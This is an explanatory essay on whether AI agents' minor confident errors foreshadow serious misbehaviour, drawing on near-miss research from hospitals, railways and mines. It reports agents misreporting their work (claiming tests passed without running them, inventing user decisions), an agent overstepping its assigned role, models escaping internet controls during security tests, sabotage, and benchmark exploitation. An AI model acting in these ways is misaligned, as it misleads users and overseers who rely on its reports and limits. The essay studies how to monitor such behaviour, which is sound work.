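# Do minor confident errors foreshadow serious misbehaviour in AI agents?

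## What is a minor confident error, and what would it mean for one to foreshadow serious misbehaviour?

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. They also report on their own work, and sometimes report falsely that a program works, a file is correct or a check passed. Most of these errors do little damage. If these errors predicted serious misconduct such as sabotage, they would be worth monitoring closely, because they are far easier to observe than the misconduct.

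Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a rounding fault in an invoicing program and then run the program's tests, which automatically check whether the code still gives the right answers. The agent changes one line and runs a syntax checker, which only looks for malformed code. The checker prints "1 file checked, 0 errors". The agent then tells the user, "Rounding fixed. All tests pass," although it hasn't run any of the tests. The user runs them the next morning, they happen to pass, and nobody is harmed.

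The log is the record of that run's messages, actions and the results the agent received, along with the agent's written reasoning if the developer keeps it. "All tests pass" is an overclaim, a statement that work is more complete, correct or verified than the log supports, whether or not the agent knew it. A confabulation is a specific false statement for which the agent had no basis, with no sign that it knew the statement was false. Some statements are both, but an agent that tells the user "you asked me to round down", when the user said nothing of the kind, has confabulated without exaggerating its work. A minor confident error is a confabulation or overclaim that the agent states without hedging and that causes little or no harm.

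Serious misbehaviour means sabotage, sustained deception, or unauthorised action with grave or irreversible effects. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case. During internal security tests in July 2026, the company's models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) present case studies of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents.

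The same false claim can be minor or serious depending on the work it describes. Wrongly reporting "All tests pass" after correcting a typo is trivial, but the same report about a change to a login system that then goes live may be grave. If a researcher counts the worst overclaims as serious misbehaviour and then asks whether overclaims go with serious misbehaviour, part of any link they find will come from their definition. A fair test needs an outcome that the researcher can identify without counting the same false sentence twice.

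### Four origins of the same false sentence

The agent may have misread real output. In the invoicing example, it would have mistaken the checker's "0 errors" for a test result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent conceded. In one, the agent had run Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, filtered the output down to a summary of 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and announced "All clean." The summary showed only that a check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

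Invention differs from misreading because the agent has no source to misread. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce's study of 8,600 coding sessions, describes an agent assigned to interview a user about a software plan. Its tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen calls came back empty. After each one, the agent's reasoning named a choice the user had supposedly made, such as "Keep both versions". The agent then saved these decisions in a file for other agents to rely on. The user was confused and asked where the answers had come from.

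In a careless overstatement, the evidence is real but too weak for the claim. Another agent in the collection of Yang and colleagues repaired a plugin that kept hanging, tested its start-up against a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that it would now start without hanging. The test gave the agent good reason to be hopeful but did not justify that assurance, and the plugin hung when the user tried it.

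An agent may also make a statement that its own reasoning shows it knew to be false. The invoicing case would be an example if the log contained a line such as "I haven't run the tests, but the user wants this finished." One agent in the Transluce study had orders to coordinate other agents and leave the work to them. It noticed that one of them had failed, made the changes itself and marked the work as a success.

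These origins differ in what they suggest about later behaviour. A misreading suggests poor comprehension, which could lead to a damaging accident but is very different from sabotage. A knowing falsehood is already a small deception, so it takes fewer assumptions to expect that a large one might follow. A count that combines all four origins could therefore look like a good or a bad predictor, depending on the proportion of each.

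### Why a log often cannot tell them apart

In the invoicing log, every action is compatible with all four explanations. Only the agent's reasoning could show which one is correct, and the record of it may be missing. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers hold records of an agent's reasoning that outside investigators usually lack. Some developers delete logs after a set period, and some customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing.

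Even a complete record of a model's reasoning can mislead, because what the model writes does not always match the process that produced its answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, still accept written reasoning as useful evidence about current models. A stated intention to deceive is usually enough to classify an error as deception, but the absence of one does not show that the error was honest. Anyone who labels logs by their written reasoning will therefore mislabel every unstated deception as an honest error.

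It is also hard to say what "knew" means here. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. An agent could likewise have learned in training that reports ending in "all tests pass" earn high marks from an automatic grader. It would then write the sentence out of habit, without any belief about the user or the tests. Distinguishing habit from strategy requires changing the circumstances, for instance by telling the agent that the user will run the tests at once, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A log records one run under one set of circumstances, so it cannot provide that comparison.

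Often a log does not even show that the statement was false. The agent in the invoicing example had no support for its claim that the tests passed, but they did pass. Yang and colleagues likewise do not treat missing support as proof that a claim is false. Of the 395 disputed claims they collected, they left 56 unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work.

Human readers disagree too. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that passed standard tests of ability without doing the task as intended. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 34 when they only had to decide whether the agent had earned its pass, and on 31 when they also had to separate deliberate exploitation from other unearned passes. The sample is small, but it suggests that judging an agent's intent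 from a log is harder than judging whether it earned its pass.

Researchers handle the uncertainty by convention. Luo and colleagues require direct evidence that the agent knowingly chose the exploit, unless the act is deceptive in itself. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* classifies the act itself. It counts a result with no source in the log as fabrication, even if the log doesn't show what the agent believed, and a misread test summary as a mistake. Both rules are defensible, but they can classify the same log differently, so a rate of "deceptive" reports means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

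### Three different predictions

People who say that small errors foreshadow large ones may be making any of three claims.

The same-run claim is that an early overclaim signals worse behaviour later in the run. One plausible mechanism is that a false report becomes a premise for later steps, or for another agent that takes over the work. Yang and colleagues name this as one of the dangers of unfaithful reporting. An agent might also conceal its first falsehood. A test of the claim would compare runs with and without an early overclaim, using the same model and similar tasks. The tasks need to be similar because long and difficult ones leave more room for errors of every size, which would produce a link by itself. If the claim held, the sensible response to an overclaim would be to pause the run.

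The same-model claim is that a version of a model that overclaims more is also more likely to do serious harm, though perhaps in quite different runs. On this claim, the link comes from how the version was trained and designed. Ezell and colleagues call such influences "system factors" and argue that they can cause whole classes of incidents. Their example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The appropriate response to more overclaiming would be to delay a version's release or restrict what it may do. Evidence on the claim is hard to gather because developers give different models different work, and the Transluce study warns against comparing its rates across models for this reason.

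In the same-organisation claim, the warning sign is that people tolerate the errors. A company that repeatedly accepts an agent's claim that "all tests pass" without checking it may also have weak permissions and inattentive monitoring. Aviation investigators already look for organisational causes, using a classification scheme that Ezell and colleagues borrow from. Its levels are the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision and the influence of the organisation. Two companies could see the same number of overclaims from the same model but face different risks, because only one acts on them.

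One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose model A overclaims in 3,000 of 10,000 runs and does serious harm in 10, while model B overclaims in 1,000 of 10,000 and does serious harm in 2. The model that overclaims more is also more dangerous. But if 3 of model A's 10 harmful runs contained an early overclaim, its rate of serious harm is one in a thousand both in the 3,000 runs with an overclaim and in the 7,000 without one. A user who sees model A overclaim then has no more reason to expect serious harm in that run than in any other.

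All three claims are worded as forecasts. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the outcome it should predict, early enough for someone to act. The need for early warning is an obstacle for the same-run claim, because agents make many of their overclaims in a closing report, when little of the run remains. A falsehood that covers up earlier sabotage is a symptom of it and comes too late to forecast it.

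The base rate of an event is how often it happens across all runs. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. FaithDetector is a program that Yang and colleagues built to find unfaithful claims. Human annotators had reached the same verdict in about 91% of the cases it flagged. That is its positive predictive value for overclaims, which are common. Sabotage is much rarer, so the same program would be wrong far more often if it were used to predict sabotage.

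### Predicting and learning

Small errors can be worth studying even if they don't help predict when or where serious misbehaviour will occur, because developers can learn from them what to fix. After the invoicing run, for example, a developer might change the software around the agent so that it attaches the test output to every report, which would be worth doing even if the agent was never going to misbehave seriously.

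People can learn from minor errors even when those errors don't predict serious misbehaviour, because a cause may be present in every run. For example, if an organisation never checks agents' claims, the check is missing from harmless and disastrous runs alike. Its absence can't show in advance which run will be disastrous, but adding the check could make every run safer.

The Institute of Medicine's *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004), a chapter on patient safety, lists three purposes for collecting reports of mishaps that ended well: to understand how small failures grow, to see which causes recur most often, and to keep staff alert. None of these purposes requires predicting the next accident. The reports also show how people caught a problem in time, which a record of disasters alone would tend to leave out.

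Learning from overclaims and fixing their causes will reduce overclaims. It will reduce serious misbehaviour only to the extent that the two share causes, as they do under the common cause hypothesis, or that the same fix happens to block both.

### Why most overclaims are not near misses

An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the patient's illness. A near miss, broadly, is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through chance or because someone caught it. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, use a stricter sense, in which a near miss never reaches the patient. In their example, a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. This is a near miss if someone notices before the blood flows, a "no harm incident" if the blood flows but happens to be compatible, and an adverse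 event if the patient reacts and dies.

Patient-safety guides differ on whether an error that the patient catches is a near miss. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a nurse who gives a patient someone else's pills, but the patient recognises the mistake and does not take them. The guide calls this a near miss. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions* counts it as an incident when a patient refuses the wrong drug, because the error reached the bedside.

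By the strict standard, most overclaims that users see are actual errors rather than near misses. When an agent wrongly reports that "All tests pass", the user receives the claim and believes it. The closest medical parallel is a patient who is given the wrong blood, which happens to be compatible. The overclaim would have been a near miss if an automatic check had compared it with the log and held the report back.

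This difference limits what we can learn from medicine. Investigators can study the defence that worked in a strict near miss, but a delivered overclaim may have been harmless only by luck, in which case there is no defence to study. Medical ratios of near misses to injuries do not apply to overclaims either, because they count a different kind of event.

A larger gap lies in the outcome. PSNet describes a near miss as identical to a preventable adverse event except in how it ended, as when luck alone determines whether the wrong blood harms a patient. If an agent falsely reports that "all tests pass", the corresponding adverse event is broken code in use, sending customers wrong invoices. Sabotage is a different kind of act from misreading a test result, because Runciman and colleagues separate errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. The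 strict near miss for sabotage would be an agent that tries to delete a company's records but lacks permission.

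## Do minor incidents predict serious harm in hospitals and industry?

The belief that small errors foreshadow large ones long predates AI agents. Its best-known form comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention*, a 1931 book on factory safety by Herbert Heinrich, whose experience was mainly in insurance. Safety managers still rely on his argument when they ask staff to report minor incidents. Researchers have tested the belief against data on injuries and deaths, which are far easier to count than sabotage by an AI agent.

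### Heinrich's ratio

Heinrich estimated from insurance claims that, of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes later studies. Frank Bird, also working for an insurer, analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. He counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible damage for every serious or disabling injury. Skiba estimated from West German records that there were 70,000 near accidents for every death.

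These figures don't agree, and Wright sees no reason they should, because each kind of work has its own pattern of incidents. Railway maintenance workers, for example, tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident. Researchers also can't recalculate Heinrich's figures. According to *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), they have no access to his database and don't know whether it covered one workplace or a whole industry.

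Bird concluded that companies should work on the hundreds of small events, because reducing them would also reduce the serious ones. Serious events would fall in proportion only if the ratio were fixed, and most of the evidence is against that. *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (Marshall, Hirmas and Singer, 2018) analysed more than 50,000 Chilean economic units over 28 months and found that Heinrich's ratio did not hold across industries and regions. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites a hospital study by Taxis and colleagues that found no fixed ratio either. Across eleven studies of medication errors, the split between minor, moderate and severe errors varied by more than chance would explain. Some of that variation may come from different definitions of severity, but a ratio that changes with the definitions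 can't be used for forecasting.

Even a constant ratio would not show that small and large accidents share causes. Suppose two factories each record 300 accidents without injury, 29 minor injuries and 1 major injury every year for ten years. In factory A, the 329 smaller events are slips on wet floors, and the major injury comes from an unguarded press. In factory B, all 330 events are tools falling from an overhead walkway. The tools usually hit the floor, sometimes graze someone and once a year strike a worker's head.

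Now suppose factory A lays non-slip mats that prevent two-thirds of its slips, and factory B puts raised edges on its walkway that prevent two-thirds of its falling tools. Factory A then has about 110 slips a year but still has one major injury a year. Factory B has about 110 falling tools a year and can expect one major injury every three years.

A changing ratio doesn't disprove shared causes either. If factory B had handed out helmets, it would have prevented most of its major injuries, even with just as many tools falling. Real ratios do change. On British roads between 1993 and 2003, the share of injury accidents that were serious fell and the share that were slight rose, while the share that were fatal barely changed.

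### The common cause hypothesis

The two factories differ in whether their small and large accidents have the same origin. According to the common cause hypothesis, minor and major incidents arise from the same pattern of causes. The Institute of Medicine presents a model of how this could happen, taken from the safety researcher Tjerk van der Schaaf. An initial failure, such as a person's mistake or a fault in a machine, creates a dangerous situation. Official defences, such as double checks, may contain it. If they don't, someone may still notice the danger and correct it, which van der Schaaf calls recovery. Without recovery, an event that would have been a near miss may become an accident.

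For example, a doctor who doesn't know a drug well might prescribe ten times the right dose. The pharmacist is busy and approves it, but a nurse thinks the syringe looks too full and calls the doctor. On another day the nurse doesn't notice, and the patient dies. The doctor's lack of knowledge and the pharmacist's workload contributed to both events, so the hospital could have discovered these problems from the near miss.

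However, staff catch some kinds of error more often than others. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1995 study by Bates and colleagues in which modest overdoses were more likely to harm patients than massive ones, because staff were more likely to give them. Both had a similar underlying cause, a lack of knowledge about the drug. If staff caught 98 of 100 massive overdoses and 30 of 100 modest ones, massive overdoses would make up 77% of the near misses but only 3% of the errors that reached a patient. A hospital that set priorities by counting near misses would then focus on the wrong errors, even though the common cause hypothesis is true in this example.

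Heinrich's evidence for shared causes was weak. He classified 50,000 accidents and found much the same causes behind major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. But Wright points out that he gave each accident only one cause, apparently chose all the causes himself, and did not report checking whether anyone else would have chosen the same ones. Later editions of his book left the analysis out. The 1980 edition, by Heinrich, Petersen and Roos, asserted instead that "different things cause severe injuries than the things that cause minor injuries". Electricity, for instance, accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but hardly any of the lesser injuries. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of the most serious cases.

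Lozada-Larsen and Laughery reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They compared 408 major and 6,435 minor injuries at a Shell site in Texas and found that workers had been doing much the same things before both kinds. For example, they had been assembling or dismantling equipment before 29% of the major injuries and 28% of the minor ones. Wright rejects this as a test of the hypothesis because knowing what workers were doing doesn't explain why they were injured.

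The objection is sound for preventing accidents, since poor training could cause both a strained back and an electrocution. For forecasting, though, the type of accident also matters. A series of strained backs would give a manager little reason to expect an electrocution, unless training for electrical work was also poor.

### Tests in hospitals

The largest hospital test supports the hypothesis that minor incidents predict serious harm. *Learning from Near Misses in Medication Errors* (Myers, Dominici and Morlock, 2008) used 836,174 medication errors from 1999 to 2005, taken from a voluntary reporting system. It counted any error that did not injure the patient as a near miss, so a near miss, like most overclaims, could be an error that nobody had caught.

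For each cause that reporters could select, such as distraction, Myers and colleagues estimated the odds that reporters selected it for errors that caused harm and for errors that didn't. They measured the correlation between the logarithms of these two sets of odds, and concluded that harmful and harmless errors had similar causes. Venturini, Franklin and colleagues, who worked with the same database, report that a later analysis by Morlock and colleagues found a high correlation. They add that some combinations of circumstances may still be more dangerous than others.

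A high correlation still allows such exceptions. Suppose reporters blame distraction for 40% of harmless errors and 35% of harmful ones, bad handwriting for 20% and 18%, and a wrongly set infusion pump for 1% and 4%. The correlation between the log odds is 0.99. Yet if 2% of all errors cause harm, a pump error is nearly four times as likely to cause harm as the average error. Myers and colleagues therefore also identified the causes most and least associated with harm, and recommended that hospitals use these too when designing prevention measures.

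The reporting system cannot show whether near misses come before harm, because it records each error separately and the comparison does not follow a ward or hospital from one year to the next. Reporters also chose which errors to report, and they usually knew the outcome when they selected a cause, which could have influenced their selection.

Tanaka, Otsubo and colleagues, in *Similarity in Predictors between Near Miss and Adverse Event among Japanese Nurses*, came closer to studying prediction. In November 2005 they surveyed nurses at five teaching hospitals in and around Tokyo about their experience, shifts, stress and working conditions. Six months later they asked the same nurses how many near misses and adverse events they had been responsible for since the first survey. The analysis covered 1,737 nurses, about half of whom reported at least one adverse event.

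Four factors predicted both near misses and adverse events: less experience, more night shifts, work on an internal medicine ward and frequent time pressure. Each extra night shift a month raised a nurse's odds of being in a group with more near misses by about 8%, with about the same increase for adverse events. But depression predicted only near misses, and poor communication among staff predicted only adverse events.

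This shows that the same circumstances can make both near misses and adverse events more likely among nurses. It doesn't show that a near miss predicts an adverse event, because Tanaka and colleagues counted both over the same six months. They also left every nurse who reported an adverse event out of the near-miss analysis, which kept the two groups separate but removed the people who could have shown whether both kinds of event tend to happen to the same nurses. Most of the adverse events were also far from catastrophic, as the question covered any injury or disadvantage to a patient, however slight.

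A smaller study of blood transfusion suggests that the potential for harm matters when comparing the causes of near misses and actual events. Wright describes how Kaplan, Battles and Mercer compared 371 such events, grouped by how bad the outcome was or could have been. They found a significant difference in causes between near misses and actual events with no ill effects, but not between those with serious or minor consequences. Their threshold for significance was strict, so they could have missed real differences in the more serious groups.

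### Tests on the railways

Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British railway company. Of these, 17 had caused death or injury, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. She assigned causes to each incident from a list of 21, ranging from lapses of attention to poor equipment design, and made 750 assignments in all. She then compared the three levels of severity by the share of assignments that went to each cause.

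Only three of the 21 causes differed significantly. Poor training, poor procedures and errors from a lack of knowledge made up a larger share of the causes of deaths and injuries than of near misses. Wright calls this qualified support for the hypothesis. When a second person independently coded 14 of the incidents, the two coders agreed on 78% of the causes.

With only seventeen serious incidents, the study could easily have missed real differences. The quality of the investigations also varied, because the company held formal inquiries into its worst accidents, while some near misses came from one employee's confidential report. Wright found an average of 4.6 causes for each incident involving death or injury and 2.9 for each near miss. An inquiry might discover poor training that a driver would never mention, so even the three differences may come from how people investigated. Wright compared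 shares instead of raw numbers to reduce this problem, but this can't correct for causes that only an inquiry would find.

A later Dutch study, *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), covered a single hazard, trains passing a red signal, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. We should expect the hypothesis to hold here, because the same mistake can lead to either outcome. A driver who misses a red signal may enter an empty stretch of line or the path of another train, depending on the track layout and the traffic.

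Results from mixed groups of accidents are less favourable. Salminen and colleagues compared 20 fatal accidents in southern Finland with 79 other serious ones and found a significant difference in their causes. Wright notes that only a few of the 14 causes differed much, and that Salminen and colleagues didn't test each cause separately. The "serious" group also included accidents that could have seriously injured someone but didn't.

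### Do workplaces with more small incidents have more deaths later?

All of these studies compare causes. To find out whether small incidents predict serious harm, researchers have to count the incidents first and then see what follows. Yorio and Moore used government records on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next.

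They reported the results as odds ratios, so a value of 1.08 means that each extra incident multiplies the odds of a death in the next year by 1.08. They first looked at each type of incident alone, and then at all types together while adjusting for hours worked at the mine.

| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Injury causing permanent disability | 6.63 | 1.37 |
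| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, every type of incident predicted deaths. But a mine where people work more hours will tend to have more cuts, broken bones and deaths, even if each hour is no more dangerous than elsewhere. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year, or had that many days of restricted work, had 17 times the odds of a death in the next year of mines that had none. After the adjustment, the figure fell to 2.7. Mines with 1 to 16 such days had about two and a half times the odds before the adjustment and no higher odds after it. Comparisons of agents need a similar adjustment for the amount of work they do.

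The incidents without injury are the closest thing in the data to near misses, and they were still linked with deaths after the adjustment. Mines that went on to have a death had 1.21 of these incidents per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 0.18 in other mines. Yorio and Moore offer an explanation that they call speculative. About 75% of these incidents were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or face of a mine, which could easily have killed someone, whereas many of the ordinary injuries may have come from hazards that rarely kill.

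But some of the link may reflect the greater danger of working underground, because the analysis didn't adjust for the type of mine. A roof can only fall in an underground mine, and almost half of the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, which are usually open pits. A manager wouldn't need to count near misses to know that underground mines are more dangerous.

The link is also too weak to predict a death at a particular mine. Only 574 of the mines, about 2%, had a fatal accident during the study. With an adjusted odds ratio of 1.02 per near miss, ten more near misses would raise the odds of a death the following year by about 22%. That could help an inspector decide which mines to visit first, but most mines with a worrying record would still have no death the next year.

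The strongest predictor was permanent disability, which is itself a serious harm. The data included 1,613 such injuries and 22,140 incidents without injury. A safety manager who waits for the more informative events will have fewer to learn from, and people will already have been seriously harmed.

Yorio and Moore argue that mines which reduce minor incidents should also expect fewer deaths, though they can't say how many fewer. Their data are better evidence that minor incidents predict deaths than that reducing minor incidents prevents them, because nobody intervened to reduce one type of incident and then counted the deaths. A mine could cut its minor injuries with better gloves without making its roof any safer. The results also depended on how injuries were grouped by severity. With the government's categories there was little sign of a triangle, but when Yorio and Moore grouped injuries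 by the number of lost or restricted days, the more severe groups predicted deaths more strongly.

### Injury rates and major accidents

Oil companies and chemical plants have particular reason to be careful with injury figures, because most of their injuries come from everyday hazards such as stairs, tools and lifting, while their disasters come from fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances. Engineers call the control of these major hazards "process safety".

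Wright cites a 1993 analysis of chemical plants, led by Tinline, that found little or no correlation between injuries that kept people off work and escapes of dangerous substances. This was true within and between companies. The researcher Andrew Hale found a likely reason at a Dutch chemical plant. Almost all such injuries there happened during activities unrelated to the chemical process, such as walking around the site or using the stairs, so preventing them would not have made a leak less likely.

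The best-known example is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City in March 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The refinery's low personal injury rate had given managers a misleading picture of its process safety. Even if the rate accurately reflected slips, cuts and falls, it didn't measure whether the refinery could keep flammable liquid and vapour contained.

Injury figures are sometimes more informative. In oil industry statistics that Wright takes from Groeneweg, the number of deaths had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of injuries that kept people off work, and 0.47 with the number after which people returned to restricted duties. But companies defined these injuries differently, and some didn't report the restricted cases at all. Company size may also explain part of the correlation, as it did in the mines.

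Long-term trends are just as hard to interpret. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book reported that the frequency of injuries in the United States had fallen by 80% over forty years, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities had fallen by 67%. The book described this as only a partial success for the policy of targeting injury frequency. Wright thinks the two declines are close enough to suggest a connection, but they could also have had separate causes. For example, employers could have fitted guards to dangerous machines and independently reduced minor cuts and bruises.

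### The evidence that learning from near misses prevents harm

If small events share causes with large ones, organisations that study and act on the small ones should have fewer serious accidents. *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses* (Woodier, 2023) found little evidence that learning from near misses had reduced harm in healthcare or the other industries it examined. Woodier reviewed 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other industries, and interviewed 52 people who worked in healthcare, aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. The result surprised him, because he had assumed that learning from near misses was beneficial and had set out to find how hospitals could do it better.

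In many of the articles, a hospital introduced a new measure, counted fewer near misses afterwards and concluded that the measure had also prevented harm. That conclusion depends on the common cause hypothesis, because the figures showed a fall only in near misses. Some authors drew this conclusion even about types of event that had never harmed anyone. Woodier also searched research from before 2000, in case it contained the original proof, and found the same reasoning.

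Woodier found mixed results among tests of the hypothesis, and he suggests that its validity depends on the industry and the type of incident. He found no tests in healthcare, though the medication and transfusion studies should count because they directly compared the causes of harmful and harmless errors. But none of the hospital studies described above measured whether acting on near misses led to fewer injured patients.

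Near misses could still be useful despite the lack of evidence. Serious harm is rare in any one place, so its absence is hard to interpret. If a ward has one fatal medication error every ten years, five years without one is weak evidence that a new rule works. Hospitals also tended to respond with weak measures. Woodier found that they often wrote or updated a policy, but found no case in which they had removed the hazard altogether. Near misses may therefore contain useful lessons that hospitals have failed to act on effectively, or the lessons may have had little to do with serious harm. The studies he reviewed can't show which explanation is right.

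A near miss before a particular disaster is also not enough to show that minor incidents predict serious harm. Woodier warns that, once people know how events ended, they easily imagine that a different response to an earlier near miss would have changed the outcome. We would also need to know how often similar near misses led to nothing. The mining study is more informative here because it included the thousands of mines where nobody died.

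### When small events do predict large ones

Hale proposed replacing Heinrich's single triangle with a separate one for each type of event. The triangle for falling rock would have a few deaths at the top and many rockfalls that hit nobody at the bottom. Slips on the stairs would have another triangle, and reducing slips would have no effect on the triangle for falling rock. Hale expected near misses to share causes with serious accidents only if they could have become serious themselves. Wright notes that nobody had tested Hale's version, but it fits the results above better than Heinrich's does.

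To help predict a serious accident, a minor incident has to involve the same hazard. Rock falls in mines and missed signals on railways meet this condition, but a twisted ankle at a refinery has nothing to do with an explosion. The mechanism should also be the same, meaning that the same failure would have caused serious harm without a defence or luck to prevent it. For example, one train driver may pass a red signal because he is tired and another because the brakes failed, so counting the incidents caused by tiredness would not help predict those caused by brake failure.

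Finally, the small event must be able to cause serious harm. A missed signal cannot cause a collision where the track layout keeps other trains away. But it may reveal that the driver is tired and could miss another signal at a busy junction, so it can still be useful for finding causes.

An agent's false claim that all tests pass can meet these conditions as a warning of broken software, but it is much less clear that it meets them as a warning of sabotage.

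An incident's potential for harm is also hard to judge. The confidential reporting system that Wright used asked railway staff to rate what their incident could have led to, and they rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal. She suggests that some staff wanted the company to take their report seriously, and that others imagined everything going wrong at once. The system's administrators then tried a rating scale of their own, but it was unreliable because the ratings depended too much on who made them.

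## Why do counts of reported near misses mislead?

Much of the hospital evidence on near misses comes from reports that staff chose to file. The number of reports depends on how many errors happen, but also on how many of them staff notice and how many of those they report:

reports = errors × chance of noticing × chance of reporting what was noticed

Suppose the staff of a hospital ward make 1,000 medication errors in a year. They notice 40% of them and report a quarter of those they notice, so the hospital receives 100 reports. The next year a new manager introduces double checks and thanks people for reporting. Staff make 800 errors, notice half of them and report half of those they notice, so the hospital receives 200 reports. A director who sees only that reports have doubled might conclude that the new manager has made the ward more dangerous, even though errors fell by a fifth.

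The opposite mistake is more worrying. Suppose errors instead rise to 1,250 and staff still notice 40%, but are now so busy that they report only a tenth of the errors they notice. The hospital receives 50 reports, half as many as before, so the ward appears to be getting safer.

### How much do voluntary reports miss?

Researchers can estimate what staff leave out of their reports by searching for errors in another way. *Monitoring Preventable Adverse Events and Near Misses* (2022) compared three methods on one group of patients at a 422-bed hospital over a year: record reviews, in which trained reviewers read patients' notes for signs of harm; daily safety briefings, in which staff mention problems aloud; and the hospital's online incident reporting system.

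| Method | Preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days | Near misses per 1,000 patient-days | Most common preventable adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record review | 19.9 | not given | Harm from drugs, pressure ulcers, infections |
| Daily briefings | 5.4 | 31.9 | Falls, pressure ulcers, infections |
| Incident reports | 3.4 | 7.8 | Falls, pressure ulcers, injuries to skin and surface blood vessels |

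The record review found almost six times as many preventable adverse events as the incident system, and a different mix of them. A fall is obvious to ward staff, but someone has to connect a patient's symptoms with a drug before they can report harm from it. A hospital that relied on incident reports would probably work on falls and overlook its medication problem.

The ratio of near misses to harm also depended on the method. The incident system recorded about two near misses for every preventable adverse event, and the briefings recorded about six. If a change of method can almost triple the ratio within one hospital in one year, ratios such as Heinrich's partly reflect how people collected the data.

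Other comparisons found even less overlap. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, took 498 adverse events that reviewers had found in the records of 14 Dutch hospitals. They searched for the same events in staff incident reports, patients' formal and informal complaints, and legal claims. Only 18 of the 498 appeared in any of these, and staff had reported just 10. Staff had filed 353 reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 of those concerned an adverse event the reviewers had found.

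The most recent American figures come from *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025 by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It covers patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025) describes the sample, in which reviewers had found 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events and had captured 94 of them in their own systems.

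Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured only 35% of the patient harm events that inspectors examined. 49% were missing, and the inspectors couldn't establish whether hospitals had captured the remaining 16%. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, so the gaps weren't confined to trivial cases.

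Hospitals captured a larger share of patient harm in the 2025 review than in the inspectors' previous one, but the increase doesn't show that staff have become more willing to report. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, from 2012, put the share at 14%, counting only what incident reporting systems captured. The 2025 review also counted other kinds of surveillance, and hospitals had found most of the 94 events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time.

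### Do hospitals with more reports have worse safety?

Underreporting would matter less for comparisons if every hospital left the same share of its errors unreported, because a hospital with twice as many reports would then have twice as many errors. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether reporting rates could be used to compare hospitals in England, where the regulator was already using them to assess hospitals.

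The data covered 148 hospital trusts, public bodies that each run one or more hospitals. Trusts sent about 67,000 reports to the national system between 2003 and 2005, but by 2013 they were sending more than a million a year. More hospitals were using the system and staff were reporting more, so the growth didn't measure how many errors staff were making.

Howell and colleagues found no significant association between trusts' reporting rates in 2011 and either their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were (correlation -0.01), or patients' ratings of their care. They concluded that reporting rates "should not be used to assess hospital safety".

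Most hospital deaths have nothing to do with an error, so death rates might not reveal a real link between reports and errors. The staff survey that Howell and colleagues used offers a more direct comparison. Reporting rates weren't significantly higher at trusts where more staff had seen an incident in the past month. They were significantly higher at trusts that encouraged reporting, and at trusts that told staff about incidents and the changes that followed. Reporting was lower where staff thought the trust punished people involved in incidents. All these correlations were weak, at 0.26 or less, so they leave most of the variation in reporting rates unexplained.

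The abstract links higher reporting to fewer legal claims per bed, but the tables show no significant link between claims and the overall reporting rate.

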